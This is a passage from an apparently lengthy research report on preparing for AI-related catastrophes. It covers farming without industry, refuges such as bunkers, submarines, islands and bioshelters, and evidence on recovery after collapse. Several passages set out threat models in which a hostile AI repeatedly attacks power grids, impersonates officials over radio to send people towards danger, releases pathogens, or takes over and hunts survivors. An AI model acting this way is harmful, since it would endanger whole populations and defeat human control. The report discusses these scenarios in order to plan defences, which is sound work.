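The yield figures could also be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The model compares places that use many inputs with places that use few, but farmers who have always worked without tractors own hand tools and suitable seeds and know how to use them. A farmer in Iowa who lost tractors and other inputs in one spring would have none of these and might do worse than the model predicts. But people would also have strong reasons to adapt, for example by planting gardens and unused land or by sending city workers to the fields.

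### Preparing to live without industry

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit co-founded by Denkenberger, studies ways to help people adapt using things they already have, since factories couldn't supply new equipment.

One proposal is to replace engines in farming and transport with animals. Animals did this work for thousands of years, but the countries that would need them most no longer have enough. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920. It now has fewer than 7 million horses, most of which have never pulled a plough, and its population has more than tripled. Breeding and training enough animals would take many years, so people would need something else for the first few harvests.

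Wood gas might fill part of the gap. Heating wood with too little air to burn it completely produces a gas that can run an ordinary engine with some modification. Europeans drove hundreds of thousands of vehicles this way during the Second World War. Nelson, Turchin and Denkenberger (2024), in *Wood Gasification*, propose it as a way to stretch fuel reserves after a global loss of electricity. People would have to build the gasifiers from scrap, so tested designs and printed instructions would be much more useful if they were prepared before a disaster.

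Farmers could also replace some factory-made fertiliser with manure, treated human waste, and crops such as beans that draw nitrogen from the air. These methods would recover only part of the lost yield, and they take planning because farmers must sow beans a season before the next crop benefits.

ALLFED's researchers have considered a worse case in which soot or dust also blocks much of the sunlight, as might happen if the attack led to nuclear war. In *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled*, Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017) suggest extracting food from leaves, growing mushrooms on dead trees, feeding the leftovers to cattle and rabbits, fishing, and growing cold-tolerant crops in the tropics. They conclude that these sources could feed everyone with minimal preparation. This conclusion is about what is technically possible, and it assumes that people cooperate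 and learn unfamiliar methods quickly while they are hungry and frightened.

ALLFED also recommends backup radio to get this knowledge to the people who need it. Shortwave signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and can travel thousands of kilometres without cables or satellites. A few protected transmitters with their own power could broadcast instructions on how to make water safe, which crops to plant and where to find food. Listeners would need only battery-powered or hand-cranked receivers. Radio would also address a problem in the RAND exercise, where officials could no longer trust the telephone network.

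### Sealed refuges or broad resilience

If a catastrophe caused only a loss of infrastructure, broad resilience would help far more than sealed refuges. Sealing a refuge does not protect against hunger, and a refuge for 150 people can feed only those inside. Measures that kept one more person in 10,000 worldwide alive until the next harvest would save about 800,000 people.

If half of today's harvest and many lightly affected farming communities remained, humanity would be very unlikely to die out. Civilization's recovery would depend on how many engineers, farmers and working local governments were left, and on whether they could communicate. A farming town with a radio, hand tools and a store of seeds would have the advantages Beckstead saw in a refuge after a social collapse, at a much lower cost, and it could start helping its neighbours at once.

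Broad measures are also useful more often. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects accidents involving AI to become a normal part of life, because companies and governments are adding unpredictable systems to networks that are already too complex for anyone to foresee every failure. Most of these accidents would be far too small to threaten civilization. A month of fuel helps a hospital in all of them, while a sealed refuge goes unused until almost everything else has failed. Sealed air matters if the AI also releases a pathogen, or if someone else does during the chaos.

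Most research on losing industry was designed for solar storms and nuclear weapons, but some of it applies unchanged to an AI catastrophe. For example, wheat needs nitrogen regardless of why fertiliser production stopped. The estimates of crop yields, designs for wood-gas engines and methods for cleaning water should carry over well if the loss of industry is as widespread and lasts as long as in those scenarios.

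Those two conditions are much less certain for AI. A cyberattack that left equipment undamaged might be over in weeks, in which case farmers would never reach the second phase of Moersdorf's model. But a solar storm passes within days, whereas an AI that was still active could attack each grid again as engineers restored it. Fear of hidden copies could also keep networks off even after the AI was gone.

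Plans made for natural disasters, such as backup radio, might need changing for an AI catastrophe. Listeners could generally believe broadcasts after a solar storm, but an AI with access to a transmitter could imitate a president's voice and send people away from food or towards contaminated water. Local officials would need a way to check messages without relying on the speaker's voice, such as code books printed and handed out beforehand.

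## Shelters, islands and bioshelters in design and in use

A refuge can, at least in principle, keep out an airborne pathogen or radioactive dust, which food stores and radios can't do. People have already built or used several kinds, from concrete shelters under Swiss apartment blocks to plastic tents in garages. They differ greatly in how long people could live in them and how well anyone has tested them.

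### Underground refuges

Baum and colleagues call complete isolation from the Earth's surface the "gold standard" for a refuge. A surface-independent refuge takes in no air, water or food from above, so contamination and looters cannot easily get in. The main difficulty underground is getting rid of heat.

The amount of heat a refuge produces depends mostly on how it gets its food. Baum and colleagues consider stockpiles, crops, and chemical synthesis, which makes edible compounds from simpler chemicals. Stockpiles are practical for a decade or so. About 600 grams of dry rice a day gives one person enough calories, so ten years' supply for 150 people would weigh about 330 tonnes and fit in a room 12 metres square, though they would also need protein, fat and vitamins. Beyond a few decades, stored food spoils and residents have to produce their own. Crops help to renew the air, but the lamps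 they need account for the megawatt of heat from Jebari's refuge. Chemical synthesis uses less energy, though the food may be less pleasant. If it converted 10% of the electrical energy into food energy, it would need about 1 kilowatt per resident, compared with 5 to 10 for crops.

Rock carries heat away slowly, so Baum and colleagues suggest spreading a refuge's heat through networks of pipes, or building near running groundwater or in ice. An underground stream of 24 litres a second could absorb a megawatt while warming by 10 °C. Digging deeper makes cooling harder. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* notes that rock gets about 25 °C hotter with each kilometre of depth, so a refuge a kilometre down could have walls at 40 °C.

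Most real shelters are not fully independent because they filter air from the surface. This is much simpler than living in a sealed space, where people have to make oxygen and remove carbon dioxide, which would otherwise kill them well before the oxygen ran out. Water is easier to supply independently, because a deep well can reach an old aquifer. Surface water can take more than a century to reach such an aquifer in significant amounts, according to *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000*, a design by the entrepreneur Ulrik Horn.

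The best-known trial of a sealed habitat took place in Biosphere 2, a 1.3-hectare glass complex in Arizona. Eight people lived there for two years from September 1991 and grew about four-fifths of their food. Over 16 months the oxygen level fell from 21% to about 14%, roughly equivalent to being at 4,000 metres, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were consuming the oxygen, and the concrete was absorbing the carbon dioxide they gave off, so plants couldn't turn it back into oxygen. The residents also lost a lot of weight and split into two factions that barely spoke. A later trial in Beijing's Lunar Palace 1, a much smaller habitat, went better. Volunteers spent 370 days there in 2017 and 2018, in alternating teams of four, and its operators reported recycling 98% of the materials.

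Biosphere 2's designers did not foresee the problem with the concrete, and people in a real refuge could not have oxygen delivered. Biosphere 2's farm covered about a fifth of a hectare and was lit by the Arizona sun. At the same yields, an underground refuge for 150 people would need nearly four hectares of crops grown under lamps. A refuge that relies on stored food and filtered outside air is therefore much more likely to work than a fully closed one, as long as the disaster ends within a decade or so.

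Switzerland and Finland have built simpler shelters for nearly everyone who lives there. *The Four Pillars*, a plan for defending whole populations against engineered pathogens, says these shelters can also withstand biological and chemical attacks, but cover only about 0.2% of the world's people. Designers planned the shelters for bombing and for stays of days or weeks underground. The Sonnenberg motorway tunnel in Lucerne, which was supposed to shelter 20,000 people, had its only large exercise in 1987. Converting the tunnel took days, and the staff had trouble closing the blast doors. The city later cut the capacity to 2,000.

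Shelters of this kind would be useful if AI helped to start a nuclear war. Radiation from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is roughly a thousandth of its level at one hour. Residents could then come out, though they might face years of failed harvests. A few weeks' supplies would help much less in a pandemic that lasted a year. Jebari's refuge could outlast such a pandemic, but it would cost $2 billion for 150 people, or about $13 million per person.

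### Submarines

A submarine can easily shed heat into the cold water around it, and it can move and hide. *Aquatic refuges* proposes converting one of the US Navy's Ohio-class submarines, which carry 155 people.

The longest a submarine is known to have stayed under water is about three months, mainly because crews run out of food. An Ohio-class submarine carries 24 missiles weighing 59 tonnes each, so replacing them would make room for 1,416 tonnes of supplies. At 5 kilograms per person per day, including spare parts and medicine, this would last 155 people five years. A submarine could also go at most about five years without an overhaul in port, since barnacles and corrosion damage the hull and machinery breaks. A refuge submarine could reduce wear by staying in one place, and in many disasters it could spend much of its time at the surface.

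Most of today's submariners are men. The cheapest proposal is to have mixed crews on existing military submarines and give them seeds, books and survival training. The paper sets out more ambitious versions too:

| Option | People | Time without help from the surface | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military submarines as they are | About 1,000 | 3–4 months | Nothing extra |
| The same submarines with mixed crews, seeds and training | About 1,000 | 4 months | $1–100 million |
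| One old submarine converted into a refuge | 100–300 | 6 months | About $1 billion |
| One new submarine designed as a refuge | 200–500 | 2 years or more | $2 billion |
| A fleet of about ten such submarines | 2,000–5,000 | 2 years or more | $100 billion |

These costs are rough, and the $2 billion figure looks too low, since the paper puts the price of the navy's newest missile submarine at $6 billion. The option in the second row is by far the best value, but its submarines would still be warships, and in a nuclear war their crews might be fighting instead of preserving humanity.

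Beckstead argued that most disasters are too large or too small for refuges to matter. *Aquatic refuges* replies with the example of asteroids. Those 10 kilometres across are about 30 times rarer than those 1 kilometre across, and those 100 kilometres across are 30 times rarer again. If submarines make the difference at around 10 kilometres, about 3% of these impacts fall in the useful range, roughly 30 times the 0.1% that are too large to survive. The example has little bearing on AI. There is no reason to think that AI catastrophes get steadily rarer as they get worse, because an AI able to kill most people may well be able to kill the rest.

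According to the paper, submarines would not help against a malicious superintelligence. Its most relevant AI scenario is a computer virus, clever but far from superintelligent, that makes military drones, household robots and self-driving cars attack people. The attack would end when the machines ran out of energy and nobody built replacements. A submarine could wait in deep water until then, and most cyberattacks could not reach it while it was submerged. The wait would be longer if the machines could run their own factories, which is RAND's fourth condition for extinction.

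### Islands

Unlike people in a sealed shelter, people on an island can farm and fish in the open. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green look for islands that are remote, fertile, geologically stable and high enough to escape a tsunami, preferably with a harbour, no airport and between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants. They compare 15 out of roughly a million islands.

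One of Turchin and Green's favourite islands is Kerguelen, the main island of a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It is 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, and the return trip by ship takes 28 days. It has fresh water, thousands of sheep and about 45 residents at a scientific station. Its lack of large trees is a serious flaw, because survivors might be unable to build ships and leave to repopulate the world. Storing tree seeds, tools and books there in advance would cost little, and Turchin and Green think stocking existing islands is better value than building new refuges.

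Islands have already kept out a deadly pandemic. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine against influenza, and nobody there died of the disease. Nearby Western Samoa, which had a similar population, let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. The quarantine's success depended on the disease arriving by ship, though. Turchin and Green warn that migrating birds could carry a pathogen to almost any island, and somebody using AI to spread an engineered disease could also bring it deliberately.

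Larger islands have a better chance of preserving an industrial society. In 2020 the researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics and put Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption* summarises their later work on catastrophes that block sunlight, such as a nuclear winter. The same three countries did well in that work, as did the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

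An island refuge needs more than food. New Zealand grows far more than its people eat, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports its diesel, along with most of its machinery and medicines. Turchin and Green think it could sustain something like mid-twentieth-century technology on its own. To do so, it would have to learn to make many things it now imports before the ones it has wore out.

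For most lesser AI-driven collapses, these islands are probably the best refuges available, because they already hold millions of people with farms, schools and governments. They are less promising in an AI takeover. Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might decide that small, remote groups posing no immediate threat are not worth the resources needed to hunt them down, but add that this could change over time. New Zealand has over five million people and an industrial economy, so a hostile AI might see it as a threat.

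### China and Western Australia during COVID-19

Baum and Adams's *Pandemic Refuges* uses COVID-19 to examine whether a whole society can act as a refuge. It studies China and Western Australia, which both kept the virus very rare during the first two years of the pandemic. Neither is an island. China has long, populated land borders, and Western Australia is part of a larger country, though mostly desert separates it from the other states. China is authoritarian and Western Australia is democratic, but Baum and Adams conclude that their shared features mattered more: centralised government, an ability to isolate themselves and a strong desire to keep the virus out.

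During the COVID-19 pandemic, Western Australia closed its border even to other Australians and recorded only about ten deaths from the disease among 2.7 million people before it reopened in March 2022. For most of that time, people could go to work, school and restaurants much as usual. This experience provides better evidence than any exercise does that a refuge can be politically acceptable and that its residents can live fairly normal lives.

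The protection was temporary. Western Australia reopened once it had vaccinated most people. China struggled to contain Omicron, a much more contagious variant, and gave up its restrictions in December 2022. Estimates of the deaths over the following months range from one to two million. Border control therefore delays infection, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime. If a vaccine or treatment never arrived, a refuge would have to stay closed until the pathogen died out elsewhere.

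COVID-19 was also a much milder test than an extinction-level pandemic would be. It killed fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it infected, so both places could tolerate an occasional case getting in, and they kept trading by sea with a world that still functioned. A deadlier disease would make people much more determined to keep the border closed, but it could also stop shipping. Closing the border would not help if an AI, or a group using one, released the pathogen on both sides.

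### Uncontacted peoples

A few groups live in isolation without intending to be anyone's refuge. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, who probably number fewer than 100, attack anyone who lands. They apparently survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed. A worldwide failure of power grids would not affect them, and Turchin and Green think they might carry on unchanged if everyone else disappeared.

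*Bioweapons shelter project launch*, an early plan from the project that led to Horn's shelters, gave possible refuges rough scores: 7.8 for small islands and similar communities, 7.6 for protecting uncontacted peoples and 5.3 for an underground bunker. The scores were tentative and the project later changed direction, but the ranking is understandable. Protecting uncontacted peoples mostly means keeping outsiders away, which costs little and is what those peoples want.

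They would be very vulnerable to a disease that did reach them, since they have little immunity even to common infections. A group of fewer than 100 is also close to the minimum for avoiding severe inbreeding. If they were the last people alive, humanity would survive, but their descendants might never choose to build an industrial civilization.

### How a bioshelter works

A bioshelter gives people in an ordinary town some of the isolation of a remote island. A fan blows filtered outside air into the shelter, which raises the pressure slightly, so air flows out through any cracks and unfiltered air can't leak in. The constant flow also removes carbon dioxide, so people can stay until they run out of food, electricity or working filters. *CBR Threat Protection* (2020), US government guidance on protection against chemical, biological and radiological threats, calls this design a Class 1 safe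 room. A Class 2 room has a filter but little or no extra pressure, so contaminated air can still leak in.

Engineers measure the protection in "logs". One log removes 90% of particles, two logs remove 99%, and so on. If N microbes reach the filters and the filters remove L logs, the average number that get through is:

N × 10^(−L)

Horn designed his shelter to withstand the release of mirror bacteria. Because the molecules of mirror bacteria are reversed, immune systems might not recognise them, and they could spread through soil and dust until the outdoor air was deadly. Horn assumes 10 million microbes per cubic metre of air, about the highest level ever recorded in a dust storm. Four people with a generous air supply use 160 cubic metres a day, or under 100,000 a year, so up to a trillion (10^12) microbes would reach the filters each year. Horn assumes that a single microbe getting in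 could kill everyone inside, and he wants to keep the chance of that to no more than 1%. The filters must therefore let through no more than one microbe in 10^14, a 14-log reduction.

A standard high-efficiency (HEPA) filter that stops 99.95% of particles provides 3.3 logs. If filters in series all work equally well, their logs add up, and five would be enough. Horn cites Cold War tests at the Los Alamos laboratory in which filters in series for plutonium plants achieved 12 logs on average and 10 in the worst case. He expects that extra filters could reach 14. But under his assumptions, 12 logs would let in about one microbe a year, and 10 logs about 100.

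Against an ordinary virus, even an engineered one, much less protection would do, because viruses that spread between people are rare in outdoor air. *The Four Pillars* aims for 3 to 5 logs in ordinary homes and offices, and it also compares several kinds of breathing equipment. The "protection factor" in this table is the number of particles outside for each one that gets through:

| Protection | Protection factor | Logs | Price |
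|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | 1–2 | $0.50–1 |
| Reusable rubber respirator | 100–1,000 or more | 2–3 or more | $20–80 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | 4 | $600–2,500 |
| Hazmat suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | 6 | $2,000–10,000 |
| Horn's bioshelter (design target) | 100 trillion | 14 | About $7,700 per person for materials |

Reusable respirators look like the best value for protecting against a pandemic that spreads from person to person. If two people each wear a respirator that filters both inhaled and exhaled air with a protection factor of 100, their combined protection factor is 10,000, because the virus has to pass through both. *The Four Pillars* estimates that protecting 12 to 45 million essential workers might be enough to keep American infrastructure running. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, the same as Jebari's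 refuge for 150 people.

Masks would not be enough if mirror bacteria filled the air. At the concentration Horn assumes, an unprotected person would breathe in up to 17 million microbes in an hour outdoors. The best suit he found has a protection factor of just over 50,000, so it could still let in more than 300. People could leave his shelter safely only if the concentration outside had fallen, or if they had further protection such as disinfected tunnels.

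### Leaks, wind and test results

Positive pressure fails if the wind pushes harder than the fan. Wind exerts a pressure on a wall of at most half the density of air times the square of the wind's speed. *Surviving Mirror Life*, a manual by a specialist in sealing houses, suggests a pressure of 25 pascals, which a wind of about 23 kilometres an hour can match. Aarhus University reports that Danish rules require 30 pascals in shelters, while a Finnish manufacturer recommends 100. A wind of about 46 kilometres an hour, which is not rare, can match 100 pascals. Horn proposes putting his shelter, an inflatable plastic bubble, inside a garage or barn to block the wind.

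Ordinary houses leak a lot of air. Builders measure the leakage with a "blower door", a fan in the doorway that creates a pressure difference of 50 pascals. *Surviving Mirror Life* gives a typical figure of about 6,800 cubic metres an hour for older houses in the north-eastern United States. At 25 pascals the leakage falls to roughly 4,300, and careful sealing might cut it to about 3,000. A large furnace fan can move up to 3,400, so it might just maintain that pressure in a carefully sealed house, but a thick filter would reduce its airflow considerably. Very airtight modern houses need only a fraction of this flow. In leakier houses, people might have to seal off a few rooms.

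In *Sealing my House Against Pathogens*, chillphysicsenjoyer describes an amateur's difficulties in trying to pressurise a British flat. The window was the hardest part to seal because tape wouldn't stick to the brick, and the writer ended up cutting a panel of insulation foam to fit. For a renter with two weeks' warning, a ready-made tent is a more realistic option.

Published tests cover only parts of the problem. Air Innovations' *Portable Contamination Control System Testing* reports that the company's equipment cleared a pressurised hospital room of detectable particles in 15 minutes. This manufacturer's test measured how quickly the air inside became clean, which is little evidence about whether one particle in 100 trillion could get in over a year. Horn found no experiments on positive pressure at the level he needs, and relies on calculations and on a cleanroom expert who thought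 it impossible for even one particle to drift in against the flow. That may well be true of a small hole while the fan is running, but a torn wall, a badly fitted filter or a power cut would be far more dangerous.

A bioshelter's electricity supply is especially vulnerable in an AI catastrophe. Horn hopes that governments would protect utility workers well enough to keep the grid on, and suggests solar panels, batteries and a propane generator as a backup. The backup would be essential if an AI had attacked the grid or officials had shut it down to stop the AI, so anyone buying a bioshelter because of AI should probably include the backup's cost in the basic price.

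Horn's estimate of $7,700 a person is for six people sharing $46,400 of materials, including power and food, and excludes labour. According to a translation in Huxiu, Business Insider interviewed a Bay Area AI researcher, identified as Henry, who was planning a shelter for less than $10,000, including three years of food. Henry's design is a positive-pressure grow tent with several HEPA filters in front of the air intake. Horn's company, Fønix, was selling a ready-made shelter for $39,000 and had taken some preorders.

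At those prices, bioshelters could protect thousands of families for the cost of one large bunker. They are the refuge best suited to an AI-assisted pandemic, and they could also help if an AI released a pathogen during a failed takeover. They would not protect people from a superintelligence that wanted to kill them, because they don't hide their occupants and the plastic is easy to cut.

### Who is building because of AI

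Henry thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He works on AI safety and gives a third of his income to organisations in the field. After the tent, he moved on to buying land in California for a more permanent shelter. Horn worries mainly that AI could speed up research on mirror life.

The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026), which draws partly on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says that some Anthropic employees have been scouting remote properties as private refuges. It also reports that foundations linked to FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, once discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building bunkers there, in case of an event that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity, but nothing came of the idea.

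The best-known remark about AI and bunkers is from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI: "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Dupré, 2025) quotes it from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. In Hao's account, Sutskever expected governments to want such a powerful technology, so the scientists behind it would need a bunker to protect them from other people.

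Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, draws the same distinction more bluntly. In 2016 he told the New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, gas masks and land he could fly to. Asked in 2023 whether he had a bunker because of AI, he said he had "structures" but that "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong", according to Business Insider. The two statements are consistent, because gas masks and antibiotics are for a pandemic or a chemical attack, and gold is for a bank failure. Such supplies could help if AI caused turmoil among humans, but they would not stop a superintelligence.

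Most bunker building isn't about AI. Business Insider also reports that Rising S, an American manufacturer, had sold 232 high-end bunkers by 2021, 200 of them in the previous five years, before ChatGPT made AI a common worry. The writer Douglas Rushkoff found that rich technologists were preparing for a vague "Event", which might be a virus, a nuclear explosion, social unrest or a computer attack. Owning a bunker is therefore weak evidence of what someone in the AI industry expects from AI, and hardly any evidence that bunkers would work against it.

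### Whether anyone can test a refuge in advance

Comments on *Bioweapons shelter project launch* point out that a refuge could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, yet its builders would get little or no feedback on whether it worked, because nobody can test it in a real extinction-level pandemic. The problems with Sonnenberg's doors and Biosphere 2's concrete suggest that large, complicated refuges have unexpected faults.

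Builders can still test shelters by blowing harmless particles at the filters and counting those that get through, measuring leaks in a strong wind, cutting the power without warning, and having volunteers live inside for a year. Cheap refuges have a large advantage because builders can test many copies. To be 95% confident that a shelter has less than a 1% chance of failing in a year, builders would need about 300 shelters to run for a year without a failure. Three hundred of Horn's shelters would cost about $12 million at the retail price, while the same test with only one $2 billion refuge would take about 300 years.

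Such trials cannot include an opponent that studies the shelter and looks for a way in, so good results would be much stronger evidence that a shelter would work in an accidental pandemic than against a hostile AI. People might also behave differently if they knew their friends outside were dying. But these limits are more a reason to trust refuges less, and perhaps to prefer simple ones, than a reason to build none, since people also rely on lifeboats that have never been through a real shipwreck.

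### Whether private refuges make catastrophe more likely

Dupré's article ends by complaining that the billionaires racing to build AI have the property, bunkers and guns to survive the consequences. The serious objection behind this is that people who decide how fast to develop AI may take risks they would otherwise refuse if they believe that they and their families would live through a disaster.

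A small increase in the chance of catastrophe would cancel a refuge's benefit. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of recovering from some catastrophe, and a refuge raises this to 90.1%. In the formula P × ΔR × V, the long-term gain is P × 0.001 × V. The original 10% chance of never recovering already means an expected loss of P × 0.1 × V, so if the refuge made the catastrophe 1% more likely (from 5% to 5.05%, say), the added loss would be as large as the gain.

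There is little evidence that refuges make their owners complacent. Altman says his preparations would be useless if AGI went wrong, and someone who believes that has no reason to be complacent about an AI takeover. Henry prepares for disaster and also spends his career trying to prevent one. Turchin and Green hope that private refuges would draw their owners' attention to preventing catastrophes. The objection is more convincing for lesser disasters, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or months of unrest, because a well-supplied estate in New Zealand might protect its owner from those.

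The danger also depends on who is protected. Respirators for essential workers and shelters for whole towns give an AI company's leaders no special protection. Jebari's plan to draft a large refuge's residents like jurors would have much the same effect, since nobody deciding how fast to build AI could count on getting a place.

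## Historical evidence and models of recovery after collapse

People who survive a catastrophe, in a refuge or outside one, still have to rebuild. How much a refuge or a seed bank can raise R, the chance of recovery, depends on how likely survivors are to recover without it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) calls the fate of survivors "perhaps the largest and most important point of uncertainty" in its field. If survivors nearly always recover, extinction is far worse for the long-term future than a disaster that kills 99% of people, and preparing for recovery adds little. If they often fail, the two outcomes may be about equally bad.

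### How few people are enough

A very small population can die out through inbreeding or bad luck. Conservation biologists use a rule of thumb that an "effective" population of 50 avoids severe inbreeding in the short term and one of 500 keeps enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. Effective size roughly counts the people who have children, so it is usually well below the total population.

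Luisa Rodriguez, who studied survival after a collapse for the Forethought Foundation in 2020, puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. An interview with her by Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, gives 300 as a number that could restore humanity. Falling below the minimum raises the risk of extinction but doesn't make it certain. Rodriguez points out that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population still grew quickly.

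Matheny's estimate that fewer than 100 people founded the populations of the Americas and Polynesia now looks too low. The geneticist Jody Hey's 2005 figure of about 70 for the Americas is an effective population size, and later work has put it nearer 250. The Polynesian figure is for the Māori of New Zealand and counts only women. The 1998 study Matheny cites estimated 50 to 100, and a 2005 study raised this to about 190. Both founding groups probably numbered in the hundreds, and they arrived knowing how to hunt, fish or farm.

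Genetic problems may not be the main danger for a group that small. In 1790 fewer than 30 people, Polynesians and mutineers from HMS Bounty, settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific. Ten years later only one of the 15 men was alive, and violence had killed most of the others. The community still grew to nearly 200 by 1856, because the women and children survived.

Evidence about much older bottlenecks is weaker. According to one theory, the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago reduced humanity to a few thousand people, but archaeologists have since found sites in South Africa and India where people seem to have lived through it without much disruption. In 2023 a team of geneticists reported that the ancestral human population had about 1,280 breeding individuals for more than 100,000 years, starting around 930,000 years ago. Other geneticists have since argued that the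 data don't support so severe a crash. Even a confirmed bottleneck would be little evidence of the odds of survival, because only the descendants of survivors are around to study it, and other populations, such as the Neanderthals, died out.

Regrowth from a few hundred people would be slow. The time needed to grow from N₀ people to N at a yearly rate g is:

t = ln(N / N₀) / g

A population of 300 would take about 860 years to reach 8 billion if it grew by 2% a year, which is close to the fastest rate at which the world's population has ever grown. It would take 1,700 years at 1%, and 17,000 years at 0.1%, which is faster than typical growth before industry. The 17,000-year figure is close to Hanson's upper limit of 20,000 years.

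### Rodriguez's survival estimates

A catastrophe would have to be extraordinarily deadly to leave only a few hundred people. Rodriguez considered three cases and judged how likely each was to lead to extinction within about a generation:

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
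| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same but worse, with biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

She guesses that the chance of extinction passes 50% somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even before counting damage to the climate or infrastructure.

Rodriguez starts with a "grace period", a term she takes from the writer Lewis Dartnell. Food in shops and warehouses might keep a reduced population alive for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm. Learning could be hard. The more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition starved in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for thousands of years, because they lacked local hunting skills. But between 1 and 2 billion people now live by subsistence farming. Rodriguez expects at least a tenth of them to keep access to the land and supplies they need, so after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, more than 50 million people would probably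 already know how to feed themselves.

The other part of her argument is a calculation of the chance that every group of survivors dies out. If there are n separate groups, and each dies out independently with probability q, that chance is qⁿ. With 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, and a 99% chance that each group dies out, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but she finds it implausible that a group so large would be 99% certain to die out.

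Rodriguez acknowledges that the weak point in her estimates is the assumption that each group of survivors lives or dies independently of the others. The assumption suits droughts and floods, which are local, but a hostile AI could threaten every group at once. If there is a 10% chance that one cause kills every group, extinction is at least 10% likely however many groups there are. Survivors might also avoid one another for fear of infection, which would keep groups too small when they could have merged. Her estimates are therefore good evidence about a lesser AI-driven collapse but very weak evidence about a takeover.

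### What past recoveries show

Surviving a catastrophe is easier than rebuilding a civilization afterwards. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and perhaps a tenth of humanity. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, but its technology and economy didn't regress. Survivors inherited the fields, tools and buildings of the dead, and wages rose because workers were scarce. This is an encouraging precedent for recovery from an AI-assisted pandemic, which would also leave machines and buildings intact.

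Hiroshima recovered quickly from the atomic bomb, which killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the city's buildings. Some trains and water pumps were running within days, and the population returned to its previous level in about a decade. But the rest of Japan was there to help, whereas after a worldwide collapse there would be no undamaged country to send engineers.

Some losses lasted much longer. The city of Rome had about a million inhabitants at its ancient peak and didn't pass that number again until the 1930s. When the palace states of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for roughly 400 years. They then adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, so their recovery of writing depended on neighbours who had kept the skill.

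In 2024 the archaeologist Philip Riris and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to roughly estimate population changes in 16 parts of the world over the past 30,000 years. Every region had repeated declines, most lasting 100 to 500 years and the longest about 2,000. Places that had suffered more downturns recovered faster, possibly because people had learned how to cope. If that is the reason, industrial societies may recover more slowly, because they have been through almost no such downturns.

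These cases may not tell us much about a global industrial collapse, because no recorded disaster has killed more than about a fifth of humanity. Industry also depends on trade more than medieval farming did. A village that lost half its people in 1349 could still make its own ploughs, but no single country today makes everything that goes into a tractor. Some resilience experts have reportedly suggested that the world economy would fail if 40% of people died or stopped working. Rodriguez doubts that this would end civilization everywhere, since billions of survivors could probably keep power and water running in at least some regions.

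Medieval Europeans also had large families, whereas women in most industrial countries now have fewer than two children on average, and survivors might keep having small families. Four surviving children per woman would take a population from 1 billion to 8 billion in three generations, while two would keep it at 1 billion. A smaller population could still be industrial, but it would support fewer specialists and recover more slowly. Losing contraception and pensions would raise birth rates, but nobody knows by how much.

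### Hanson's argument about retracing the past

Hanson thinks a very small group of survivors could not go straight back to an industrial economy. A hundred people can't run a factory, and perhaps not even a farming society. Their machines would break, and most of their books would describe things that only a large economy can make. They would have to start by hunting and gathering, turn to simple farming once there were enough of them, and return to industry only when the farming population was large and dense. In a passage Beckstead quotes, Hanson therefore suggests filling a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" and their own tools, instead of engineers and computers.

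Historical rates give some idea of how long recovery might take. Farming took about 2,000 years to become established in the Near East after the first attempts. In a 2024 paper analysing 23 regional histories, Tobias Wand and Daniel Hoyer found that societies typically needed about 2,500 years to grow from early farming to the complexity of a large pre-industrial state. The move from there to industry took around 500 years, counting from about 1500, when the share of people working on farms began to fall. That makes about 5,000 years in all. This total excludes the time before each change began, and humans lived as hunter-gatherers for well over 200,000 years before farming.

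Beckstead replies that Hanson's argument requires everyone outside the refuge to be dead. He expects many people to survive a social collapse, including farmers, hunters and people who already live off the grid, so refuge staff would be a tiny fraction of the people with the necessary skills. But he sees one way the staff could matter. The historian Joel Mokyr has argued that modern technology grew out of particular scientific habits in Europe and might otherwise never have appeared anywhere. If so, isolated peoples might survive a catastrophe without ever building an industrial society. People who knew how science works would be more likely to build one, though Beckstead says they might still fail.

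Both arguments are sound for the cases they cover. With a hundred survivors, Hanson is probably right, and a library of engineering textbooks would help them little. Beckstead's reply is much stronger if 800,000 or more people survive, and even RAND's 99.99% lethal disease would leave that many.

### How long rebuilding might take

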